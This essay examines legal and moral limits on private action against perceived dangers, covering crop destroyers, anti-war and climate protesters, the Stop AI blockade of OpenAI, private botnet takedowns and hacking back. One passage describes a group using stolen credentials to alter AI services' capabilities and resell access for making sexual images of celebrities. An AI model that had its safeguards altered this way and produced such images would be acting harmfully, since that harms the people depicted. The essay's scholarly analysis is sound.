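On 26 July 1999, Lord Melchett, the executive director of Greenpeace UK, and 27 other activists cut down GM maize that the company AgrEvo was testing in a field at Lyng in Norfolk. Prosecutors charged them with theft and criminal damage. In April 2000 a jury at Norwich Crown Court acquitted them of theft but couldn't agree on the criminal damage charge. A second jury acquitted them of that charge in September 2000.

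The activists relied on the 1971 Act. They said the maize was about to flower and its pollen would contaminate nearby crops. Under the Act, such a belief doesn't have to be justified, so long as it is honest. A juror could therefore vote to acquit while thinking Greenpeace was wrong about GM maize.

Judges had already limited this generous wording. In *R v Hill* (1989), a woman had planned to cut the fence of an American base in Wales with a hacksaw blade. She feared that the base would attract a Soviet nuclear strike that would destroy her home, and hoped that enough cut fences would persuade the Americans to leave. The Court of Appeal didn't doubt her sincerity, but it held that the judge should decide whether cutting a fence could count as protecting her house, and that the connection was too remote. The connection was much more direct for the Lyng activists, since cut maize releases no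 pollen.

A jury's acquittal binds only the parties. Later courts must follow higher courts' rulings on law, but a jury decides only whether the prosecution has proved its case against the defendants. It gives no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the Lyng jurors accepted the danger, accepted only that the activists believed in it, or simply disliked the prosecution. Some campaigners understood the limits of an acquittal at the time. After another group of crop-pullers won their case, GMWatch's *Court victory and more crops pulled* warned readers that the victory created no precedent and that pulling up crops was still "on the edge of legality."

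Recent trials over a single raid show that the outcome can depend heavily on the jury and the charge. In August 2024, Palestine Action members broke into the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems' factory near Bristol and damaged equipment. A jury cleared six of them of aggravated burglary in February 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Vindication* (2026), the six admitted the break-in and denied only that their sledgehammers were offensive weapons, so the jury could acquit them without accepting that the raid was justified. In August 2026, a different jury tried eight more people over the raid. Novara Media's *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for over 37 hours, convicted one of criminal damage and reached no verdicts on the other seven, who may face a retrial.

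After an acquittal, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to clarify the law for future cases without changing the verdict. The court did so in March 2024, after a jury cleared a climate protester who had relied on another part of the 1971 Act, which provides a defence for people who believed the owners would have consented if they had known of the damage and its circumstances. The judges held that those circumstances do not include the importance of the cause, so later defendants could no longer use the defence as this protester had.

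### The French crop destroyers

The French defence of necessity (*état de nécessité*), in article 122-7 of the penal code, covers a person who faces a present or imminent danger to themselves, others or property and does something necessary to protect them, unless the means are out of proportion to the threat. José Bové, a farmers' leader, pleaded necessity after helping to destroy GM rice at a research centre in Montpellier in 1999. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, rejected his appeal in November 2002.

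The plea then had one notable success. In 2004 and 2005, activists calling themselves *faucheurs volontaires* (voluntary reapers) cut down trial plots of Monsanto's GM maize near Orléans. The Orléans criminal court acquitted 49 of them in December 2005, reasoning that genes spreading uncontrolled from the plots were a present danger to other people's crops. The prosecutor appealed, and the court of appeal convicted the activists in June 2006. The Court of Cassation let the convictions stand in 2007.

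The courts disagreed about what counted as the danger. The trial court treated the spread of genes as damage already under way. Under the stricter view that prevailed, the harm the activists feared was uncertain, and they had lawful ways to oppose crop trials that the state had authorised.

The acquittals over Lyng were final, but a higher court overturned those at Orléans after six months. The French trial judges had given reasons, which the higher court could examine and reject.

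### Bombers at Fairford

Jones and Milling broke into the air base at Fairford in Gloucestershire, where American bombers were waiting, on the night of 13 March 2003, a week before the invasion of Iraq. They damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers, according to the House of Lords judgment in *R v Jones*. Other protesters tried to reach the bombers a few days later. The protesters argued that the invasion would be a crime of aggression under international law, and that they had used reasonable force to prevent a crime.

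On 29 March 2006 the five judges held unanimously that aggression is a crime under customary international law but not under the law of England and Wales, as the High Court later summarised in *R (oao Al Rabbat) v Westminster Magistrates Court* (2017). They didn't decide whether the war was criminal. The plea failed because the 1967 Act allows force to prevent a "crime", which the judges read as a crime under domestic law. The note *R v Jones* (2006), by the London solicitors' association LCCSA, explains that for the same reason, protesters charged with aggravated trespass couldn't argue that the work they had disrupted at the bases was unlawful.

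Lord Hoffmann also argued more broadly that a modern state entrusts the use of force to the police and the armed forces. A citizen may still use force in an emergency when the police can't arrive in time, for example to stop an imminent crime or catch an escaping criminal. Otherwise the citizen must call the authorities. If they refuse to act, the citizen can ask a court to order them to. If the court refuses, the citizen has to persuade the government or the legislature. "The law will not tolerate vigilantes," he wrote. On this view, whether force was reasonable depends partly on whether there is a state whose job is to enforce the law, even if the citizen sincerely believes the state has got it wrong.

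By this reasoning, if the regulator refuses Alder, the next step is to go to a judge, and if the judge refuses, to Parliament. None of these refusals would make Friday's release an emergency. Hoffmann's argument is less convincing when the remaining remedies are too slow to matter, or when the courts won't hear the question. A week before the invasion, the Fairford protesters had only politics left, because they could not have obtained a ruling on the war before the bombers took off, and English judges have long been reluctant to review a government's decision to go to war.

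Hoffmann listed *Monsanto v Tilly* among the cases in which protesters claim that their honest opinion about a dangerous activity justifies trespass or damage. The Court of Appeal later quoted this passage in *Roberts, Blevins & Loizou v R* (2018). He thought such defendants were using the courts as a platform and would "seldom if ever" have an arguable legal basis for their claims. But he also praised civil disobedience as an honourable tradition in which protesters keep the damage modest and accept the penalty, and the authorities and courts respond with restraint.

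The 2018 case shows that this restraint can lead to a lighter sentence. The trial judge had jailed three men for 15 or 16 months for climbing onto lorries to obstruct a fracking site in Lancashire. The Court of Appeal replaced the prison terms with conditional discharges. The men's motives helped to reduce their sentences but did not undo their convictions.

The Fairford defendants still had to face juries, and some could argue lawful excuse under the 1971 Act, a defence that depended on what they believed. The country's highest court had ruled against them on the law in March 2006, but in May 2007 a Bristol jury acquitted Toby Olditch and Philip Pritchard, who had set out to disable the bombers.

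### Indirect civil disobedience in America

American courts usually divide the necessity defence into four elements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, requires defendants to show that they chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected their conduct to avert it directly, and had no legal alternative. A judge who finds inadequate evidence for any one element can keep the defence from the jury, so American protesters often lose the defence before the trial begins.

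The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). In December 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted that America should keep its tax dollars out of El Salvador, and splashed fake blood on the counters and walls. The trial judge refused to let the defendants plead necessity, and the appeal court agreed. It held that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the object of the protest, although it could have ruled on the weakness of their evidence alone. The protesters were not objecting to the laws against obstructing a tax office, whereas someone who sits at a segregated lunch counter to protest against segregation breaks the law in dispute.

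The court found that in such protests, the necessity defence must fail on several elements. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as a legal harm, so there is no greater evil to weigh against the offence. Splashing blood in Tucson also could not stop the spending, because policymakers in Washington would first have to change their minds. People can always petition Congress instead, which the court held is a reasonable alternative even when it is unlikely to succeed.

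Much of this reasoning fits a private halt poorly. Congress had not adopted a policy of releasing Birch's software. The argument about causation also has little force, because it applies to protests that work by persuasion, and disabling the servers would stop the release directly.

Ken Ward closed a valve on 11 October 2016 as one of a group of climate activists who shut down oil pipelines in several states. His trial judge in Washington State excluded all evidence of necessity. The state's Court of Appeals overturned his conviction in April 2019 because this had violated his constitutional right to present a defence (Legal Newsline, *Environmental activist's conviction overturned*). The court held that a jury should have heard the argument, but did not rule that closing the valve was justified. Two years later the Washington Supreme Court refused the defence to a clergyman who had blocked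 trains carrying fossil fuels. It held that he still had reasonable legal alternatives even though earlier lawful efforts had failed, which makes the defence hard for later activists to use.

In a related case in Minnesota, the defendants had won the right to argue necessity and prepared expert testimony on the climate. But the judge dismissed the charges because the prosecution hadn't proved any damage, according to Legal Newsline's *Focus switches to climate activist pastor allowed to present necessity defense*. One defendant said she was relieved, but disappointed to miss the trial they had hoped for.

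### The chain on OpenAI's door

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI padlocked a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front. The offices were closed that day. Guido Reichstadter, who fitted the lock, claimed a "right of necessity" to block the company without violence because, he said, it was putting people's lives in imminent danger, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Police told the protesters that they could carry on from the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused, the police cited them and had the chain cut off.

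Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had spent 40 years at City College of San Francisco, was the first of the group to stand trial in the city. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) lists four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, Kaufmyn said as the trial began that she could face up to a year in jail and that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity.

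Under California's standard jury instruction on necessity, the defendant must prove on the balance of probabilities that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also prove that she believed the act was necessary, that a reasonable person in her position would have believed it too, and that she did not contribute substantially to the emergency.

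The defence had hoped to question OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dangers. A member of its team served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025, but a court quashed it the next month. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who has long warned about the technology, did testify for Kaufmyn, so the jury heard at least one expert defence witness, an opportunity the defendants in *Schoon* did not have. His testimony doesn't establish that Judge Michael Begert told the jurors they could acquit on grounds of necessity. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reports only that Kaufmyn argued her actions were necessary and that the jury rejected the argument.

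The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. Mishaan said afterwards that the judge had dismissed the business-interference count because of free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, though later press reports still included it. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, and Mishaan expected her to serve seven. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August, and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* says she is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development. Two co-defendants, Reichstadter and the group's co-founder Sam Kirchner, were awaiting trial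 in December 2025. At that time, a warrant was out for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed a hearing.

Defendants like these in California may also be able to argue that they honestly believed necessity protected them. Wayne Hsiung, an animal-rights activist, trespassed on farms after a law professor and a former prosecutor had advised him that his plans were lawful. The state's Court of Appeal rejected his necessity defence but reversed his convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business. According to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the court held that an honest but mistaken belief that necessity protected him could show that he lacked the intent those offences require. Kaufmyn faced the same kind of trespass charge, but the argument would not have helped her with every count,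 and it does not make anyone's conduct lawful. KRCB reported that the prosecutor in Hsiung's case responded that strong beliefs "do not create a legal right to trespass".

### A danger that is probable, disputed and not immediate

Stop AI's members often cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated a 20% chance that AI of the kind now being developed could wipe out humanity. Kaufmyn said there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. Many experts think the risk is far lower or much further away, and a court has no good way to settle the question. In a case reported by The Canary, an English judge convicted a fossil-fuel protester and contrasted his plea with the Great Fire of London, when people pulled down houses to save others from immediate danger. Everyone could see the fire in London, and the same was true of the San Francisco fire in 1849.

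A court could multiply the harm by its probability, as Alder did, but this gives almost no guidance when the harm is extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so a padlock that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives in expectation, while taking up a few hours of police time. The padlock would pass any test that weighed only the harms, but so would burning the building down, if that had a slightly larger effect on the odds. Nearly all the limits on the defence therefore have to come from its other elements.

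There is a real risk of escalation. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities believed had come from Kirchner. Stop AI, from which he had separated, said it feared that he might get a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. The group is committed to nonviolence, but a court that accepted its estimate of the danger from AI would need some other reason to reject a necessity defense from the next defendant, who might have done something much worse.

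The defendants' best reply is that there is no regulator and that waiting until the harm is imminent could be too late. Courts ask whether a harm is imminent because waiting usually does little damage. Officials can investigate a more distant harm, and if they get it wrong, society can compensate the victims and change the rules. Nobody could do that after human extinction. The last chance to act might also pass long before the harm occurs, perhaps when an AI system becomes too capable for people to control, and nobody knows when that will be. A court could therefore ask whether this was one of the last real chances to prevent the harm, rather than how soon the harm would come. The Model Penal Code, a draft code that many American states have drawn on, does not separately require imminence in its version of the defence.

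The defendants can add that *Monsanto v Tilly* assumed a public body was controlling the danger. A British government department had licensed the oilseed rape trials, but in February 2025 no American agency had to approve a general-purpose AI system before a company trained or released it. Altman himself had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", so the protesters weren't relying only on their own opinion.

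This reply is persuasive about imminence and weakens the argument for deferring to a regulator, but it doesn't justify the blockade. If nobody knows when the last chance will come, there is no reason to think it fell on a particular Saturday in February, and a protester could make the same claim every weekend for years. The protesters also had a legal alternative, because a legislature that has passed no law can still pass one. Kaufmyn seemed to accept this after her conviction, when she said that the group was turning its attention to the politicians at City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies."

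Causation is an even bigger problem, because chaining the doors of an empty office doesn't slow the training of an AI system. Reichstadter defended the blockades partly by saying that they had gained attention around the world, the same purpose the English judges attributed to the crop-pullers. A halt that worked, such as disabling a data centre, would meet the causation requirement much better, but it would also cause far more damage and bring far heavier charges, and the danger would be just as disputed.

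The plea would be most plausible for a person who knew of a specific release hours away, could explain how it would kill people, had tried the authorities and got no answer, and could stop it with little damage. Alder's situation on Thursday night is much closer to this than Stop AI's was. But Alder's engineers put the danger at 2%, and Alder would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable person would have shut down a competitor's servers on those odds, knowing that about 20 people would probably die as a result.

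## Private takedowns of worms and botnets

Monsanto had a government licence for its crops, and Birch sincerely believes that its software is safe. People who write worms or run botnets can seldom offer a similar defence. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely, often to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic. Anyone who runs a botnet for profit is culpable, so even the strictest account of liability allows others to take it away. But the malicious program runs on other people's computers, and its instructions often pass through companies that have done nothing wrong. Much of the harm from private takedowns has fallen on these computer owners and companies.

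### Welchia and BrickerBot

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread to hundreds of thousands of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. A week later somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged the networks it was supposed to protect. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it put the State Department's system for checking visa applicants' backgrounds out of action for several hours.

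Welchia's author could argue that most owners would have agreed to the repair, since hardly anyone wants a worm on their computer and the patch was free. But network managers often test a patch before installing it, because it can break other software, and Welchia took away that choice. The emergency had also eased by the time Welchia appeared on 18 August. Blaster was set to attack a Microsoft website on 16 August, but Microsoft avoided the attack by taking the address out of use, and people could already remove Blaster with free tools. Nobody could recall Welchia once networks began to clog.

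In 2016 attackers built a botnet called Mirai out of cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords. That October a Mirai botnet made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for hours. In April 2017 the security company Radware described BrickerBot, a program built to search the internet for similar devices and corrupt their memory, so that neither attackers nor their owners could use them. Its anonymous author, who went by the name Janitor, said the program tried to secure a device first and destroyed it only if that failed. The Janitor claimed responsibility for an attack that hit more than 60,000 modems in India. On retiring at the end of the year, the Janitor claimed to have hit more than ten million devices in total, a figure that nobody has verified.

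The Janitor's defence was that manufacturers and governments had watched months of record-breaking attacks without fixing the problem. That complaint was fair, but the device owners bore the loss, and somebody who buys a camera and plugs it in is no more liable than McMahan's man with the rigged phone. The Janitor therefore needed a lesser-evil justification, which would normally entitle the owner to a new camera, but the owner can't claim one from an anonymous programmer.

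### Registering the WannaCry domain

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and some hospitals turned ambulances away. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in Devon, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web domain that nobody owned, and he registered it that afternoon for $10.69. WannaCry shut itself down whenever it received a response from that domain, so it did not encrypt files on most of the machines it reached afterwards.

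Hutchins seems to have wronged nobody. He broke into no computers, the address he bought was on sale to anyone, and no innocent owner lost a device or a connection. He could also have taken the site down again within minutes. The emergency was as visible as the San Francisco fire, and no court could have dealt with it in an afternoon. Many other researchers could have bought the address too, which raises the unilateralist's curse, but the curse matters little when an action does so little harm and is so easy to undo.

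Hutchins was also lucky. He later wrote that he had registered the address as a matter of routine, to track infections, without knowing that this would stop the worm. For a while he feared that the registration had set off the encryption, because a colleague had told him so. Somebody could have written a worm that worked that way, and taking the site down would then have been much less useful, since it wouldn't have decrypted anyone's files. Over the following days, attackers used botnets to try to knock the address offline, which would have let WannaCry resume, and hospitals depended on Hutchins' small employer to keep it running.

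Few botnets have an unclaimed address that switches them off. The addresses that control a botnet usually belong to the criminals or to a company whose services they use. A private actor who wants to take over one of these addresses must either break in or get a court to order the companies that administer addresses to transfer it.

### Getting a court order

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers and investigators, has gone to court against botnets since February 2010, when it acted against Waledac, a spam botnet of hundreds of thousands of computers. In March 2011 it obtained court orders to seize the servers behind Rustock, which sent over 30 billion spam emails a day at its peak, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. The unit has filed around 40 cases, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026).

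The papers from one recent case show the usual sequence. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) concerns two malicious programs, one that gives criminals access to a computer and one that steals passwords from it. On 10 June 2026 Microsoft filed a complaint in a federal court in Miami against five unknown people, "John Does 1–5", with an emergency motion to seal the case. The next day, without hearing from the defendants, the court sealed the case and granted a temporary restraining order against them. Microsoft published the papers on 24 June with a notice that also served as the summons. The court modified its order on 25 June and replaced it on 7 July with a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends. Defendants have 21 days after service to answer, so anyone who first learned of the case from the notice had about a week left when the court issued the injunction.

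Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a restraining order without notice only if sworn evidence shows that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can respond. The applicant's lawyer must also explain why the defendant should get no warning. In botnet cases, lawyers argue that criminals who were warned would move to other servers and destroy the evidence. The order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it or the defendant agrees to a longer period. The defendant can ask the judge to lift it after giving the applicant two days' notice. The applicant normally has to post a bond, which the court can use to compensate anyone wrongly restrained.

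Other companies follow the same steps. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), Google applied under seal to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York for an order against the people running BadBox 2.0, a botnet of over ten million devices. The court granted the order on 30 May, extended it a week later until 27 June, and then issued a preliminary injunction.

The applicant also needs a legal claim of its own. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), Microsoft relied on the federal computer crime statute, trademark law and older claims such as trespass to goods. In the Amadey case, it used racketeering law to treat separate groups that shared servers as a single conspiracy. Microsoft can bring such claims because the criminals break into its customers' computers and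 imitate its brand. Alder would struggle to find a claim, because Birch has not entered Alder's systems or copied its logo, and a danger to people who drink the water in other cities is not an injury to Alder. The cities or their residents would be much better plaintiffs.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

Most of Microsoft's recent targets sell tools and services to other criminals, including phishing kits, which help them trick people into giving up their passwords.

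| Announced | Target | What it did | What Microsoft and its partners took |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lumma Stealer | Stole passwords and infected over 394,000 Windows devices in about two months | About 2,300 domains |
| September 2025 | RaccoonO365 | Sold imitations of Microsoft's sign-in pages, which criminals used to steal at least 5,000 passwords | 338 websites |
| January 2026 | RedVDS | Rented out virtual computers used in frauds costing Americans about $70 million | Its marketplaces and customer portals |
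| May 2026 | Fox Tempest | Made malicious programs look like verified software | Its online infrastructure |
| June 2026 | Amadey and StealC | Infected over 140,000 computers in two weeks | Over 200 control servers |
| October 2026 | YAM Store | Sold phishing tools behind over 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers since January | Its domains and over 20,000 accounts |

The RedVDS case was Microsoft's first civil action outside the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. A British company hosted the service, so Microsoft obtained an order in the UK as well as in Florida. In the YAM Store case, TechRadar's *What appears to be a simple scam message* reports that a Florida federal court ordered the domains seized, while Microsoft disabled the accounts itself.

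Microsoft has also used these procedures against people who abuse AI services. In December 2024 it sued ten unknown members of a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group broke into AI accounts with stolen customer credentials, altered what the services could do, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. The court issued a restraining order and an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. After the case became public in January, members began to blame one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

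This hardly counts as halting another party's AI. The AI services included Microsoft's own, and a provider can close a stolen account without a court order. Microsoft needed the order for the website, which belonged to somebody else. A closer case, announced in September 2026, involved EvilTokens, an AI service built for crime that analysed hijacked mailboxes and helped prepare frauds. CircleID's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens AI Cybercrime Service Linked to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* reports that Microsoft seized the service's websites and disabled its domains. But a product designed for fraud raises none of the liability questions that a sincere developer's product would.

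It is hard to say how much crime these operations prevent, because users of a popular tool often move to another when investigators shut it down. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged this after acting against Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that had gained customers when other services were shut down. Microsoft argues that repeated disruption raises criminals' costs and stops any single service from staying dominant, and it points to arrests in Egypt and Nigeria. That may well be right, but any harm to bystanders should be weighed only against the crime that a takedown prevents rather than displaces, which is probably much less than all the crime that passed through the seized servers.

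### Citadel, 2013

Citadel was a program that recorded what people typed, including their banking passwords. Criminals used it to build more than 1,400 botnets, and investigators blamed it for over $500 million in losses. On 5 June 2013, Microsoft technicians accompanied by US marshals seized servers at data centres in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, according to *Microsoft, FBI Shutter Citadel Botnets Seeking to End $500M Crime Spree* (Lemos, 2013). Microsoft also took over more than 4,000 domains and pointed them at its own server, a technique called sinkholing that makes infected computers contact the investigator's server instead of the criminal's.

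Nearly 1,000 of those domains already belonged to security researchers running their own sinkholes, according to The Register's *Microsoft borks botnet takedown in Citadel snafu* (2013). A Swiss project founded by the researcher Roman Hüssy lost more than 300. The researchers had been using the domains to find infected computers, and volunteers at the Shadowserver Foundation had passed the findings on to the affected networks until the seizure cut off those warnings. Jisc's *citadel* (2013), a notice to British universities, said that reports of infections might fall over the coming weeks because the researchers could no longer see them.

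Microsoft had made the same mistake a year earlier in an operation against a related program, ZeuS. At that time it could say that nobody had an easy way to tell researchers' domains from criminals'. But by 2013 the Swiss project had set up a private register of sinkholes to prevent such mix-ups.

The other complaint was about the new settings that Microsoft's server sent to infected machines, which let them reach antivirus companies' websites again. One researcher objected that this changed people's computers without their knowledge or consent and could be illegal in many countries. Microsoft was doing on a small scale what Welchia had done, though far more carefully and with a court order for the operation.

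The benefit was large. Microsoft estimated that it had freed more than 1.2 million computers from criminal control, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Liberates More Than 1.2 Million PCs From Citadel Botnet*. It also planned to share what it learned with internet providers and national response teams so that they could clean infected machines, which would make up for some of the researchers' lost warnings. But the researchers' losses were, in Lazar's terms, extra harm without extra protection. They did nothing to free those computers, and checking the domains against the register beforehand would probably have prevented many of them.

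### No-IP, 2014

In 2014 Microsoft seized domains from a legitimate company. No-IP, the trading name of Vitalwerks in Nevada, gives people a fixed name for a home computer or camera whose numerical address keeps changing. Criminals also used the service. On 19 June Microsoft applied for a restraining order without notifying No-IP, and a week later the court put Microsoft in charge of 23 of No-IP's domains. On 30 June Richard Domingues Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that two families of malicious software relied heavily on No-IP and that Microsoft had detected them more than 7.4 million times in a year.

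Each domain carried a very large number of customers' hostnames. Microsoft had listed about 18,400 of these as malicious and was supposed to block them and let everything else through, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic. Nearly five million hostnames stopped working and 1.8 million customers' sites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). That is more than 200 hostnames for each one on Microsoft's list. No-IP's marketing manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that only a little over 2,000 of the listed hostnames were still active at the time. One customer who commented on No-IP's account of the takeover had used cameras to watch over his infirm mother, who lived alone.

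Microsoft said on 1 July that it had fixed the fault, but No-IP disputed this. On 2 July, after hearing from No-IP's lawyers, Microsoft agreed to give the domains back before the court had ordered it to. It returned 22 that day and the last one on 3 July. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users were back online after nearly a week.

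The companies announced a settlement on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved, acknowledged that a "technical error" had caused the outages, and said it regretted any inconvenience to customers. No-IP agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. No-IP's *Update to Microsoft Takedown* says the other terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft paid No-IP anything. The public statement offered customers no money, although several commenters on No-IP's site said they had lost business.

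No-IP insists that an email or a phone call to its abuse team would have been enough. If so, the seizure failed the necessity test. Boscovich had written that the company did too little despite many reports from security researchers. If that was true, another report might have achieved nothing. Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit* called the seizure a gross abuse of the legal process, but the court's order allowed it, giving Microsoft control of whole domains on the understanding that it would filter them properly.

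### What a judge adds

A court order provides legal authority and outside checks that the people who wrote Welchia and BrickerBot could not provide for themselves. It lets a private company act on other people's property, but only within limits set by someone else. The public can usually read the papers once the court unseals them, so No-IP could compare what Microsoft had promised with what it did. The applicant uses its own name and remains answerable to the judge, who can change or end the order. In some long-running cases against hackers linked to governments, a court monitor has also overseen further seizures. In one case this continued until March 2025, more than eight years after Microsoft first sued.

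A judge who hears only one side is much less able to find out the facts, because the evidence about the danger, the list of targets and the likely side effects all comes from the applicant. The judge is likely to repeat any mistakes in it. According to a passage that a reader posted on DShield's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (2014), the court papers contained the claim that Vitalwerks "will suffer no harm" from the order. No-IP could have corrected this at once, because it knew that its servers handled billions of queries a day. It could also have told the judge which listed names were still active. Professional rules in most American states require a lawyer at a one-sided hearing to disclose every material fact they know, including unhelpful ones, but Microsoft's lawyers could not disclose what only No-IP knew.

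The later hearing often doesn't fill this gap as intended, because criminals seldom appear in court to defend a botnet. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York made a March 2020 preliminary injunction permanent 18 months later through a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant fails to respond. Innocent companies and their customers have the most reason to object, but they may learn of the order only when their connections fail. The bond is of little use to those customers because it covers only parties to the case.

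Secrecy makes much more sense against unknown criminals who could disappear overnight than against No-IP, a Nevada company with an abuse department. A judge could have sealed the case against the two foreign defendants and still called No-IP in to explain what seizing its domains would do. Alder has an even weaker argument for secrecy, because Birch has an office and lawyers and has already heard the objection to its software. If one of the cities sued to stop Friday's release, a judge could summon both firms' engineers on Thursday and ask them about the 2%.

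## Private hacking of attackers, and the United States programme of August 2026

Microsoft got its first order in the Amadey case a day after filing its complaint, but a company with intruders in its network may not want to wait even that long. It may consider hacking back, which means entering or disrupting the computers an attacker is using rather than defending one's own. Suppose a bank in Ohio finds that somebody is copying its customers' files to a server in Rotterdam. The server belongs to a dental clinic, whose staff don't know that criminals are using it. The bank's engineers see a way in and could delete the files, look for clues about the thieves, or shut the machine down.

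### What American law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to deliberately damage a computer by sending it code or commands without authorisation. The Act protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. It has no exception for victims of hacking. The bank would therefore break the law by copying the server's logs, and again by wiping its disk. The clinic could probably sue for the damage.

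In March 2026 the White House promised in a strategy document to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, and The Economist reported that America was telling firms to hack back. But the following month, IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) pointed out that a strategy document can't amend a criminal statute.

The bank can lawfully remove the intruders from its own network, as Hugging Face did to another company's AI agents in July 2026. It can also block the Rotterdam server, warn the clinic, call the FBI, or go to court, as Microsoft does. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly allows firms to defend their own systems, but not by breaking into or harming systems whose owners haven't consented.

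If prosecutors charged the bank, it might not be able to plead necessity. In 2001 the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise that defence when the statute doesn't provide for it. But prosecutors don't always charge victims who retaliate. The New York Times reported in 2010 that Google's engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan while tracing an attack from China, and no charges followed.

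### The case for letting victims hack back

In 2012 Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued that the Act might already permit some hacking back. The statute doesn't define "authorization", and Baker thought a victim could claim a right to follow its own stolen data onto the thief's machine. The law professor Orin Kerr replied that the Act concerns authorisation to use a computer, and that owning some of the data on a computer doesn't give anyone that authorisation. If a burglar hides your television in a neighbour's garage, you still need the neighbour's permission to enter the garage. Kerr's reading fits the text better, since the offence is accessing a "computer" without authorisation.

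Baker's arguments about what the law should be are stronger. He doubts that the government has enough investigators to protect everyone, and he thinks attackers are about as careless as their victims, so a determined company can often find out who they are. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026). Some of the largest companies could do a great deal to reduce these losses. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank, says their intelligence capabilities are close to those of a state.

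The moral case is also reasonably good as far as the thieves are concerned, because they are culpable and so have no complaint if the bank deletes what they stole. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016), questioned whether hacking back would be vigilantism in any objectionable sense. People give up private enforcement in return for the state's protection, so they have less reason to hold back where the state can't protect them. The English crop-pullers could not make this argument, because the government had licensed the crops. In the bank's case, the police may be too busy to act, but no official has decided that the thieves may keep the files.

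### Wrong targets and escalation

Before it acts, the bank has to work out where the attack came from. Criminals often route their attacks through several hijacked computers. If the bank has to trace three steps, and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it has about a 73% chance of reaching the right machine. Governments have also suspected the wrong people. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Baghdad. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

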